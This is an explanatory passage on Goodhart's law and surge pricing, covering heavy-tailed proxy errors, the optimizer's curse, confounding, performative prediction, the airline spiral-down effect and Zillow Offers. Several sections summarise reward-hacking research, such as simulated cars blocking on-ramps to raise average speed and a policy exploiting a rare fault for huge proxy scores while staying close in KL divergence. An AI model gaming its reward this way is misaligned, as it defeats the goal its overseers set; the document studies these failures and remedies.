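Let M be the proxy, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them, so that M = G + ξ. Some writers define ξ with the opposite sign, as G = M + ξ. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how the expected value of G changes as one selects options with higher and higher M. They assume at first that ξ is independent of G. The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger.

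Suppose a price's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one price scores 11 on the proxy. The proxy's error must then be between 10, if the price is excellent, and 11, if it is worthless. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is about 36,000 times as likely as an error of 11, so the price is almost certainly good. If errors follow a power law in which their probability falls with the fourth power of their size, an error of 10 is only about 1.5 times as likely, so the high score is very weak evidence that the price is good.

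The next table gives the expected value of G at three proxy scores, for three distributions of ξ with similar spreads. A price chosen at random would have an expected G of 0.5.

| Distribution of ξ | M = 2 | M = 11 | M = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Power law (density 3/ξ⁴ for ξ ≥ 1) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

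With normal errors, raising the proxy keeps improving the goal. Exponential errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of size, so a score of 101 is no more informative than a score of 2. With power-law errors, the goal improves at first and then falls back towards 0.5, by which point the search is finding only large errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, M and G stay correlated among the top scores and G approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation fades to zero but G still approaches its maximum, as in the normal row. In the weak case, G stays below some level short of its maximum, as in the other two rows. In the strong case, G falls to its minimum. The terms changed between the two papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an outcome strong whenever the correlation among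 the top scores turns negative, so they would call the power-law row strong.

Heavy-tailed errors do no harm if the goal has a heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal G and the error ξ both follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores approaches 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach similar conclusions by a separate proof. If errors are independent of the goal and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting for a very high score ends up no better than not selecting at all.

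Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula for normal errors, one could select as narrowly as about one option in 50 billion before the proxy lost its value. With a bounded goal and power-law errors, they warn against selecting anything narrower than the top 14 per cent. The 14 per cent limit doesn't apply generally, since the damage began much later in their example with a power-law goal.

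If a measure's error depends on the value of the goal, selecting for the measure can be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal G, yet selecting for the measure M drives G towards minus infinity. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so the very highest scores come mostly from terrible options. A forecast trained on ordinary evenings could have a mild version of this problem if it made its largest errors on nights like that of the Sydney siege, when a high price does the most harm.

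A lighter tail can also make the goal collapse faster, as in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples with dependent errors. When the proxy reaches ten times the smallest possible error, the expected goal is roughly a hundredth in a heavy-tailed version and a thousandth in a lighter-tailed one. This happens because the example ties each large error to a small value of the goal, and does so more tightly when the tail is light. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the error and the goal are related, as well as how heavy the tail is.

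Platforms do not publish the errors in their pricing forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table fits surge pricing. A zone can complete only a limited number of trips, which rules out a heavy tail in the strict sense. But Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity can be heavy-tailed in effect if its values get large enough and follow the same pattern up to the limit.

Feedback is one possible source of such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown. The measure they used to pick a version estimated the drift incorrectly, although its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The version that scored best on this measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They consider the simulation only suggestive, but pricing involves a similar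 loop. Riders who keep seeing high fares may stop checking the app, and a test on last month's data leaves that out.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the discrepancy depends on a goal that nobody can write down in full. They are writing about general-purpose AI, which has to satisfy human preferences of every kind. A ride-hailing platform is better placed because it can later observe some of what it cares about, such as whether riders and drivers stay, and use that to estimate part of the discrepancy.

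### Failure without error

A proxy can also fail when every number is exact. Suppose a platform can choose between three pricing policies, and the true value of a policy is the number of trips per hour plus four times drivers' hourly pay in pounds. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Trips per hour | Drivers' hourly pay | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | £16 | 144 |
| B | 100 | £18 | 172 |
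| C | 104 | £11 | 148 |

A platform that maximises trips alone chooses C. Compared with B, C adds four trips but cuts drivers' pay by £7 an hour, so the true value drops by 24. The result doesn't depend much on the weight of four, because B beats C whenever a pound of hourly pay is worth more than about 0.57 of a trip. Trips are a reasonable guide for choosing between A and B, where the busier policy also pays better, but not between B and C.

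*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It studies programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Each policy, or rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the program takes each action in each situation. The feasible points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the goal each increase steadily in one fixed direction through this solid, and the angle between the two directions measures how far the proxy departs from the goal.

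A program that climbs as steeply as possible starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. The goal rises too, as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees. When the program reaches a face, it cannot continue in that direction, so it turns and slides along the face towards a higher proxy score. The goal may start to fall after this turn or any later one.

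The three pricing policies behave this way if the platform can mix them, using each for a share of the time. It starts with A and increases trips while holding pay at £16. True value rises from 144 to about 165, when the platform is using B five-sevenths of the time and C two-sevenths, and completing about 101 trips an hour. After that, it can increase trips only by using C more, which lowers pay. When it uses C all the time, it completes 104 trips an hour, and true value has fallen to 148.

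The last three trips therefore reduced true value by 17 points. A better forecast would not have prevented this, because the platform already had the exact figures. It needed a score that included pay. *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes a similar point with a cloud of points cut off at the edge of a ball. Searching more of the cloud for the highest proxy score improves the goal at first, because the two are correlated. Once the search reaches the edge, the shape of the ball determines what it finds.

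Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are by generating many small artificial environments, including grids and branching trees, and drawing goals and proxies at random. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This suggests that drops are fairly common but far from inevitable, although the figure depends on how they drew the environments and is not an estimate for real pricing. Drops were less likely when the angle between proxy and goal was small.

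### Stopping early

If optimising the proxy first raises the goal and then lowers it, the platform can try to stop before the decline. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires only the proxy and an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal. The program tracks how much the proxy gains per unit of movement, with the proxy scaled so that this rate starts at 1. The rate drops each time the direction of movement changes, and the program stops when it falls below the sine of the upper limit.

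In the pricing example, each unit of movement at first adds one trip. Along the edge from B to C it adds only about half a trip, because most of the movement is a fall in pay. The goal lies 76 degrees from the proxy, and the sine of 76 degrees is 0.97, so the platform stops at the turn with a true value of 165. (The angle would change if pay were in pence. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every policy in frequencies.)

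The platform has avoided the drop to 148, but it hasn't found B, which is worth 172. Nothing in the trip count indicates that B is better. In the experiments, the rule also prevented every drop but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as performance on any goal within the assumed angle might begin to fall.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed angle is large enough. If a platform assumes that trips and true value are more closely aligned than they are, it may continue to C. To choose the angle, it needs independent information about its goal, such as an occasional survey of what drivers earn after costs.

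*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports restraint in optimisation with a result called Goldilocks' law. Under fairly mild conditions, no matter how little information about the goal a proxy can carry, some proxy will improve on current performance if the optimiser's abilities are limited enough. The theorem shows only that such a limit exists, so a platform would still have to find it.

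### Staying close to a known policy

Another remedy penalises the program for departing from a policy whose results people already know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the danger of such departures with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But cars trained only to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Measured by commuting time, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving.

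Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a score that is positively correlated with the goal in the situations that arise under a base policy. A platform's base policy could be its current prices. They call it reward hacking when a program optimises the proxy and does worse on the goal than the base policy did. By this definition, switching to C is reward hacking for a platform that starts from B. It isn't for one that starts from A, because C is worth 148 and A only 144. Both switches are proxy failures, because B was available and is worth more than C.

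They then prove a lower limit on the change in the goal:

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there.

For example, let r be 0.8, and suppose the platform has used many combinations of price and market conditions equally often. A new policy that keeps half of the combinations and uses each twice as often has a χ² of 1. If it raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations, the goal must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. A policy that keeps a fifth of the combinations and uses each five times as often has a χ² of 4. If it raises the proxy by 1.1 standard deviations, the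 lower bound is (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, which is negative, so the goal may have fallen even though the proxy rose more than under the first policy.

The formula rests on demanding assumptions. Someone must know r, which means measuring the goal at least in a sample. The new policy must also stay within situations that the base policy sometimes reaches, so the guarantee doesn't cover charging five times the standard fare if the platform has never done so. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. And if drivers earn little under current prices, staying close to those prices keeps their earnings low.

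A platform that checks each price change separately can also miss their combined effect. A fare increase of 3 per cent a month looks small, but it doubles fares in two years. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in a diabetes simulator, where a program gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare the situations that two policies lead to, as well as the individual actions. In the traffic simulator, a penalty based on this comparison cut commuting time to about half that of ordinary driving. Penalties on actions alone brought no improvement over the base policy in the diabetes simulator or in a simulated pandemic. But these results use the penalty strength that worked best for the true goal, and a platform that cannot observe its goal would have to guess that strength.

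A weaker penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Developers of language models commonly use one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can keep this divergence close to zero and still raise the proxy without limit, while the goal doesn't improve at all. The policy acts normally almost all the time and very rarely does something with an enormous score. For example, a pricing program might charge ordinary fares in 999 hours out of 1,000 and spend the other hour exploiting a fault that credits it with a million trips. Its recorded average would rise by 1,000 trips an hour, but no more people would get rides.

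Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler way of staying close to a trusted policy, called quantilisation. The program picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the options that the trusted policy would produce, rather than taking the option with the highest score. If the trusted policy's forecasts are wrong by two trips on average, a random choice from the top tenth overstates trips by at most 20 on average, and a choice from the top thousandth by up to 2,000. The platform still has to decide which policy to trust and how much error to accept.

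*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the program against the least favourable goal that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The method improved worst-case results in five simulated environments. Like the bound above, it requires someone to estimate the correlation.

### One name for several failures

Some critics object that "Goodhart's law" lumps together failures that have little in common. Garrabrant concedes that the law is not a single phenomenon. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that the regressional mechanism isn't an example of the law. On its account, if seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than shorter ones, height is as good a guide at the top of the range as anywhere else, and no pattern has collapsed. The reply also argues that the adversarial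 category is too broad.

The point about the regressional mechanism is right for normal errors. A price with a higher score then still does better on average than one with a lower score, and the platform's only mistake is to expect too much from it. In the power-law row of the table, the errors are also independent of the goal, but selecting for higher scores eventually makes the outcome worse. Whether regressional error is harmless therefore depends on how heavy its tail is, which is a reason to keep it in the theory.

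Manheim, responding to the same post, agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He argued that failures involving several people are the single-actor failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. His later article *Building less-flawed metrics* instead sorts problems by cause: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, correlations used in ways that create perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. Confusion about the goal has no counterpart among the four mechanisms, but it is common in arguments about surge pricing, where people often say that a price "works" without saying for whom.

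*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, notes that the four mechanisms do not mean that every proxy becomes harmful, or that more optimisation always makes things worse. When a proxy does fail, what the platform should do depends on the mechanism, and the remedies conflict. If its forecasts have only light-tailed noise, it should still charge the price with the highest score. If that price lies far outside past experience, it should choose a more moderate one. If it has been raising the completion rate by driving riders away, it needs to attract cars, because a more moderate price only reduces the damage. If people exploit the rule, *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret, but then riders, drivers and regulators could not check it.

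## Pricing on predicted trips

A platform learns how many trips a price produces only after charging it, so it has to set prices using forecasts. Uber has not published the rule that turns its forecasts into multipliers, so the examples below assume a simple rule in which the system forecasts the trips or revenue for each possible multiplier and charges the one with the highest forecast. The forecast is the proxy, and the actual trips or revenue are the intended outcome. Even if the platform cares only about that outcome, the multiplier with the highest forecast can produce fewer trips or less revenue than another would have.

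### Choosing the highest forecast

Suppose five multipliers would each produce exactly 100 trips in an evening, and the platform picks the one with the highest forecast. Its forecasts are unbiased (right on average), but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 trips. The highest of five such forecasts averages about 112, so the platform expects 112 trips and gets 100. With fifty candidate multipliers, the highest forecast averages about 122, even though the market is the same, because a longer list makes a large overestimate more likely.

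Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They show that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the best should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. (It is a case of the regressional mechanism described above.)

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often wins on that value rather than through forecast error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If forecasts err by 10 trips and the options are 10 trips apart, the system picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the winning forecast is on average 5.4 trips too high. If the options are 20 trips apart, it picks the best one 92 per cent of the time, and the average excess is 2.1 trips. The original paper gave these excesses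 as only 2.2 and 0.5 trips because of a simulation error.

When all the options are equally good, the platform expects too many trips but loses none by its choice. It loses trips only if it gives up a better option. Suppose it has used a multiplier of 1.2 for years and knows that this yields 105 trips an evening. It then switches to the one of five new multipliers with the highest forecast, which is 112 trips. The true yield is 100, so the platform loses five trips an evening. If it had subtracted the expected excess of 12 from that forecast, it would have kept the old multiplier.

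Some forecasts are less reliable than others, and the platform chooses multipliers with unreliable forecasts too often. Suppose again that five multipliers would all yield 100 trips, but four forecasts have errors of about 3 trips and the fifth has errors of about 15. The platform chooses the fifth multiplier about 42 per cent of the time, instead of the 20 per cent expected if all the forecasts were equally reliable, and when it does, the forecast is about 14 trips too high. In surge pricing, the extreme multipliers are likely to have the least reliable forecasts, because the platform has rarely charged them. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) studied UberX in four American cities in the first half of 2015. About 21 per cent of sessions had a surge, and only about 4 per cent of those, or less than 1 per cent of all sessions, had a multiplier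 of 3 or more.

The standard remedy is to pull each forecast towards the average, and to pull hardest on the noisiest. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which means that it uses what is known about the whole group of options to adjust the estimate for each. With normal errors the adjustment is

adjusted forecast = m + (forecast − m) × t² / (t² + s²)

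where m is the average true result across multipliers, t is how much the true results typically vary around it, and s is the typical error of the forecast in question. Let m be 100 trips and t be 5. A multiplier of 1.2 has a forecast of 108 and an error of 3, and a multiplier of 3.0 has a forecast of 120 and an error of 15. The formula keeps 74 per cent of the first forecast's excess over 100 and only 10 per cent of the second's. The adjusted forecasts are about 106 and 102, so the platform should charge 1.2. Charging the price with the highest raw forecast is sensible under light-tailed noise only if the forecasts are about equally noisy.

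### High prices on busy nights

Shrinking a forecast towards the average does not help if the forecast is wrong on average. That can easily happen when a platform learns from its own past prices, because it charged high prices when demand was high.

Suppose the records show 300 trips at a multiplier of 1.8 on Friday evening and 100 trips at 1.0 on Tuesday evening. A straight line through these two points rises by 25 trips for every 0.1 increase in the multiplier, as if higher prices attracted riders. Now suppose riders' price elasticity is actually −0.5 and there are always enough cars. The table compares the line's forecasts with the trips riders would take at each price.

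| | Multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 1.8 | Multiplier 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the line | 100 | 300 | 475 |
| True result on Tuesday | 100 | 75 | 63 |
| True result on Friday | 402 | 300 | 255 |

A system that maximises forecast trips would charge 2.5 on both evenings. On Friday it would forecast 475 trips but get 255, whereas the standard fare would have brought 402. This is a causal failure, in the terms of the previous section, and it results from what statisticians call confounding. A third factor, the greater demand on Fridays, raises both the price and the number of trips.

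The platform can and should add the day of the week to its model, but demand also varies from one Friday to the next because of things like rain or a football match. The surge algorithm raises the price in response to these bursts of demand, so a forecasting model without data on the rain will attribute the extra trips to the price. Better surge pricing makes this error harder to correct. The more closely the price follows demand, the less it varies for other reasons, and only variation for other reasons can show how riders respond to it.

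Which figure the platform predicts also matters. In the example, about 160 people open the app on Tuesday and 62 or 63 per cent of them request a ride. On Friday about 644 open it and 47 per cent request one. Trips triple but conversion falls, so a model of conversion would at least get the direction of the price effect right. In Cohen and colleagues' data, 62 per cent of sessions at the standard fare ended in a request, compared with 39 per cent of those at a multiplier above 2.

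### When a wrong estimate still gives a good price

A biased estimate of demand does not always lead to a bad price. Kallus and Bertsimas (2023), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational Data-Driven Optimization*, studied companies that have no better option than to predict revenue from past prices and choose the price with the highest predicted revenue. They derived limits on how much revenue this approach can lose and developed a statistical test of whether its prices fall measurably short of the best ones. When they applied the test to data on interest-rate setting, the approach generally did well, though with some limitations.

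An invented example shows why a moderate bias can lose little revenue. Suppose 200 − 50x people ride at multiplier x. Revenue is highest at a multiplier of 2, where 100 riders pay double and bring in the equivalent of 200 standard fares. The platform has mostly charged about 1.5, so it knows that 125 people ride at that price, but confounding distorts its estimate of how quickly riders drop out as the price rises.

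| Estimated loss of riders per unit of x | Price the platform picks | True revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (correct) | 2.0 | 200 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 195 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 24 |

An estimate that is a fifth too low costs the platform about 2 per cent of its revenue, because revenue changes little near its peak. An estimate that is three-fifths too low costs it 88 per cent. If the estimate has the wrong sign, as in the example of Friday and Tuesday, the calculation has no best price and the system charges the most its limits allow. Kallus and Bertsimas's result is therefore reassuring for a platform whose bias is small, but the platform needs some price changes unrelated to demand to find out whether its bias is small.

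### What Uber's rounding revealed

Uber used to create such changes by accident when it rounded its multipliers, and Castillo used this rounding in the Houston study. Cohen and colleagues had used the same method earlier, comparing sessions just below and just above each point at which the displayed multiplier changed. For example, the step from 1.2 to 1.3 raised the fare by 8.3 per cent.

The study used about 48 million UberX sessions in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco from January to June 2015. Two of its five authors worked at Uber, and the researchers chose the data together with the company. At the step from a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3, the price rose by 8.3 per cent and the share of sessions that ended in a request fell by about 3 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about −0.36. The researchers repeated the calculation at every step up to a multiplier of 5, pooling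 the higher steps because they had fewer sessions there. Most of the estimates lay between −0.4 and −0.6, and the weighted average was −0.55.

The expected wait also fell by about eight seconds at each step, because some riders gave up at the higher price and left more cars free. A shorter wait attracts riders, which hides part of the effect of the price. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this by using a second instance of rounding. Uber predicted waits in seconds but showed them in whole minutes, so two riders with almost identical waits could see figures a minute apart.

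They also checked whether riders at high multipliers were more desperate. Uber limited how fast the multiplier could rise, to at most 0.5 in the first step, so in a sudden shortage some riders saw 1.5 when the algorithm had calculated 2, 3 or more. These riders requested trips about as often as those who saw 1.5 in ordinary conditions.

At multipliers up to 1.5, the simple comparison of price and conversion gave elasticities only slightly closer to zero than the rounding method did. Confounding therefore seems to have been mild among people in these four cities who had already opened the app. It is a much greater risk in a forecast of total trips, which also has to predict how many people will open the app.

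Castillo reports that Uber stopped rounding after the spring of 2017. The change made prices follow the algorithm's calculation more exactly, but it also ended the accidental experiment that rounding had created. A platform that doesn't round has to deliberately randomize some fares to get the same information, and those experiments can be biased too.

Even a correct elasticity is dangerous in a system that maximises predicted revenue. At −0.55, a price increase of 10 per cent loses about 5 per cent of requests and raises revenue by about 4 per cent. If the elasticity stayed the same at every price, the system would keep raising the multiplier without limit. Castillo found that Uber's prices in 2017 were well below the level that would have maximised short-run profit, which suggests that the company did not price this way. It had good reason not to, since the rounding method measures only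 how people respond in the minute after they see a fare.

### Riders who leave no record

Completed trips can't exceed the number that the available cars can serve. If a zone has 20 cars and each can make one trip in the next 15 minutes, the count is 20 whether 25 people want a ride or 60 do. Such demand data are censored, meaning that true demand is known only to be at least as high as the recorded figure. A forecast trained on trip counts would be the same in both cases, although a higher price would help far more when 60 people want a ride.

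Requests are a better measure than trips here, and sessions are better still, because they include people who saw the price and left. It is unclear when Uber began recording sessions without a request. Castillo writes that Uber kept no data on them before March 2017, but Cohen and colleagues analysed millions of them from 2015. Perhaps the two studies used records with different levels of detail.

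Grouping activity into sessions also loses information. Both studies treat a rider's activity as one session until the rider has been inactive for half an hour, and Castillo assigns each session the last price the rider saw. Suppose someone opens the app, sees a surge multiplier of 2.0, waits 20 minutes and then requests a ride at 1.2. The data contain one purchase at 1.2 and no refusal at 2.0. If many riders do this, high prices will seem to deter riders less than they do.

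People who never open the app are the hardest to account for. Suppose 100 people in a district want to go home at midnight on Fridays, and the platform starts charging double. At first, all 100 look at the fare and 50 request a ride. After a few months, 40 of the 100 expect the high fare and no longer look. Only 8 of those 40 would have paid it, so requests fall from 50 to 42. But conversion rises from 50 per cent to 70 per cent (42 of the 60 who still look), because the people who stopped looking would mostly have said no.

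The platform now tests the standard fare for one night without announcing it. Of the 60 people who still open the app, 54 request a ride, so halving the price appears to add 12 trips. If the platform kept the lower fare until everybody knew about it, 21 of the 40 people who no longer open the app would also ride, and the gain would be 33 trips. The test measures an elasticity of −0.36, but the long-run elasticity is about −0.84.

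These numbers are invented, but their direction agrees with the evidence. Castillo separates the short-run response of people with the app open from the long-run decision to open it, and finds that riders respond more to price in the long run, though still less than proportionally. Cohen and colleagues warn that their result covers only the short run. They estimate that riders would lose about $18 million if Uber broke down for a day, which matches their estimate for the whole United States. If Uber left for good, riders would find substitutes and competitors would arrive, so the daily loss would be smaller.

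The missing riders also affect any estimate of the service's value. To calculate rider surplus, Cohen and colleagues had to know how many people would still ride at every higher price. They had no estimates for multipliers near 5 and beyond, so they assumed that nobody would pay more than 4.9 times the standard fare. If they had extended the elasticity measured at the highest multipliers, their estimate of surplus would have been 34 per cent larger. A platform with rider surplus among its objectives has to make some assumption of this kind.

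### Forecasts that change their own data

In the midnight example, the platform's price determined who would appear in next month's records. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave a general account of this problem in a 2020 paper, "Performative Prediction". A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a platform raises fares because it forecasts heavy demand, the higher fares will reduce demand.

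Let θ be the settings of a forecasting model, and D(θ) the data that result when the platform acts on that model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit D(θ) better, so retraining on D(θ) does not change it. A model is performatively optimal if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would fit the data that other model would produce. A model can meet one goal without meeting the other, and a company that keeps retraining on its latest data is pursuing only stability.

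They prove that repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved. For example, suppose a platform uses last night's requests as tonight's forecast and charges more when the forecast is high. If requests equal 180 minus half the forecast, a starting forecast of 100 leads to 130 requests, then 115, then about 123, and the figures soon settle at 120. If each forecast request instead deters 1.2 real ones, the figures run 100, 60, 108, 50, 120 and swing more and more widely. In this example, the figures settle only if each forecast request deters fewer than one real request.

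At 120 the forecast is perfectly accurate, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the price that goes with it is good for riders, drivers or the platform. Staff who judge the model by its forecasting errors would find no reason to change it.

### The airline spiral

Airlines faced an extreme form of this problem before ride-hailing existed. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) explains how an airline that keeps updating its forecasts can drive its own revenue down.

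An airline that sells the same seats at a high and a low fare reserves some for high-fare customers. The number reserved is called the protection level, and once only that many seats remain, the airline stops selling the low fare. A common method, Littlewood's rule, reserves a seat if the chance of selling it at the high fare, multiplied by that fare, is greater than the low fare. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline should reserve a seat if that chance is above one in four, so it reserves enough seats to cover high-fare demand on three flights out of four.

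The rule works if some customers want only the high fare and others want only the low one. It can fail when customers who would pay 400 buy at 100 whenever they can. Eijken (2009), in the student thesis *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, works through an example simple enough to check by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 people want to fly each time. All of them would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The airline starts with the best possible policy, which is to reserve every seat for the 400 fare.

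| Flights | Seats reserved | Sold at 400 | Sold at 100 | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On the first flight, the airline sells 50 seats at the high fare and concludes that high-fare demand is 50. It reserves 50 seats at that fare on the second flight, which leaves ten for sale at 100. Ten customers buy them, so the airline records 40 high-fare sales. By the fifth flight, three of the four records show 40, and the rule cuts the reserve to 40. That puts 20 cheap seats on sale, and high-fare sales fall to 30. Each later cut takes about four times as many flights as the one before, because it takes more low counts to outweigh a longer history. By flight 257, the airline's revenue per flight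 has fallen by three-quarters, although every customer would still pay 400.

Although the airline in this example has a record of every customer, it goes wrong because it treats high-fare demand as fixed, when that demand depends on how many cheap seats are on sale. By the end, it correctly forecasts that nobody will buy at 400.

Updating the forecast can be worse than leaving a mistaken one alone. A conference version of the same work, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), describes a plane with 100 seats, fares of 1 and 0.7, and three groups of customers: some who buy only the low fare, some who buy only the high fare, and some who buy whichever is cheaper. The best protection level is 95. An airline that overlooks the flexible group would start at 70 and, ignoring chance variation, would earn about 91 per flight if it stayed there. In the simulation, the airline started at 100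 and updated the level from its sales. The level fell to zero, the worst possible value, where revenue is about 70.

The protection level does not always spiral down. In Eijken's setting, if exactly 60 people want the 60 seats, a protection level of 60 or less stays the same. If 70 people want them and the airline records everyone it turns away, the level rises to 70, and the airline finds the right policy by itself. Eijken also simulated a rule that accounts for customers who switch between fares, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

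A ride-hailing platform could produce the same pattern if it offered a cheaper fare to riders who agree to wait, then estimated demand for the ordinary fare from ordinary-fare sales. In the midnight example, fares would tend to spiral upwards instead. High fares drive away the riders who care most about price, so the remaining riders look insensitive to it and the next estimate seems to justify an even higher fare. No public evidence shows that either has happened with Uber's or Lyft's forecasts.

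### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, is a clear example of a company losing money on its own price forecasts. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which used the company's price estimates to buy homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business.

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

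The owner of a home usually knows things about it that are missing from an algorithm's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, and can compare the offer with other bids. Suppose Zillow offers its estimate of each home's value, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of $15,000. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept any offer above that, half of them accept, and the average accepted offer is about $12,000 too high. If Zillow lowers every offer by $15,000, only about 16 per cent of owners accept, and Zillow still overpays them by an average of about $8,000. Here the sellers select the overestimates, whereas a platform that picks its own highest forecast selects them itself. Zillow could make money only from owners who would take less than the market price in return for a quick and certain sale.

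Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave a different explanation: "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He told investors that the forecasts had missed in both directions, with the return on the homes Zillow sold swinging from a gain of about 5.8 per cent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. Selection by sellers alone would not produce that swing. Most likely, rapidly rising house prices offset any overpayment in the spring, and the overpayment led to losses once the rise slowed. Zillow also reported that only about a tenth of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had accepted one. Selection could therefore have had a large effect, but Zillow's published figures don't separate it from the effect of the market forecast.

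## Trip counts, busy drivers and supply ratios

Ride-hailing companies can count idle cars, busy cars and completed trips almost without error, but each of these figures can improve while the service gets worse. Forecasting them more accurately does not solve this problem. Uber cites both trip throughput and capacity utilisation when describing its pricing, but the weight it gives each is unknown, so the examples below assume a platform that pursues one figure at a time.

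### Idle, on the way, or carrying a passenger

The wild goose chase follows from simple accounting. Castillo and colleagues divide the drivers at work, L, into three groups. Some are idle (I). Others are carrying a passenger, and their number is tQ, where Q is the number of trips per minute and t is the length of a trip. If four trips start every minute and each lasts 15 minutes, 60 drivers have a passenger at any moment. By the same reasoning, TQ drivers are on their way to a pickup, where T is the pickup time. So

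L = I + tQ + TQ

and therefore

Q = (L − I) / (t + T(I)).

The pickup time T falls as the number of idle drivers I rises, because the nearest car is closer. If cars are scattered evenly over a flat area, quadrupling their number halves the distance to the nearest one. The next table uses invented figures: 100 drivers, 15-minute trips and a pickup time of 20/√I minutes.

| Idle drivers | Pickup time (minutes) | Driving to a pickup | Carrying a passenger | Trips per minute | Share of drivers not idle |
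|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 16 | 59 | 3.95 | 75% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 21 | 63 | 4.20 | 84% |
| 9 | 6.7 | 28 | 63 | 4.20 | 91% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 38 | 58 | 3.84 | 96% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 57 | 42 | 2.83 | 99% |

Trips peak at about 4.24 a minute, when 12 drivers are idle. When the number of idle drivers falls from 25 to 16, nine more drivers are busy and each pickup takes only a minute longer, so the market completes more trips. When it falls from 9 to 1, eight more drivers are busy, but the number of trips drops by a third because more than half of all drivers are heading for a pickup.

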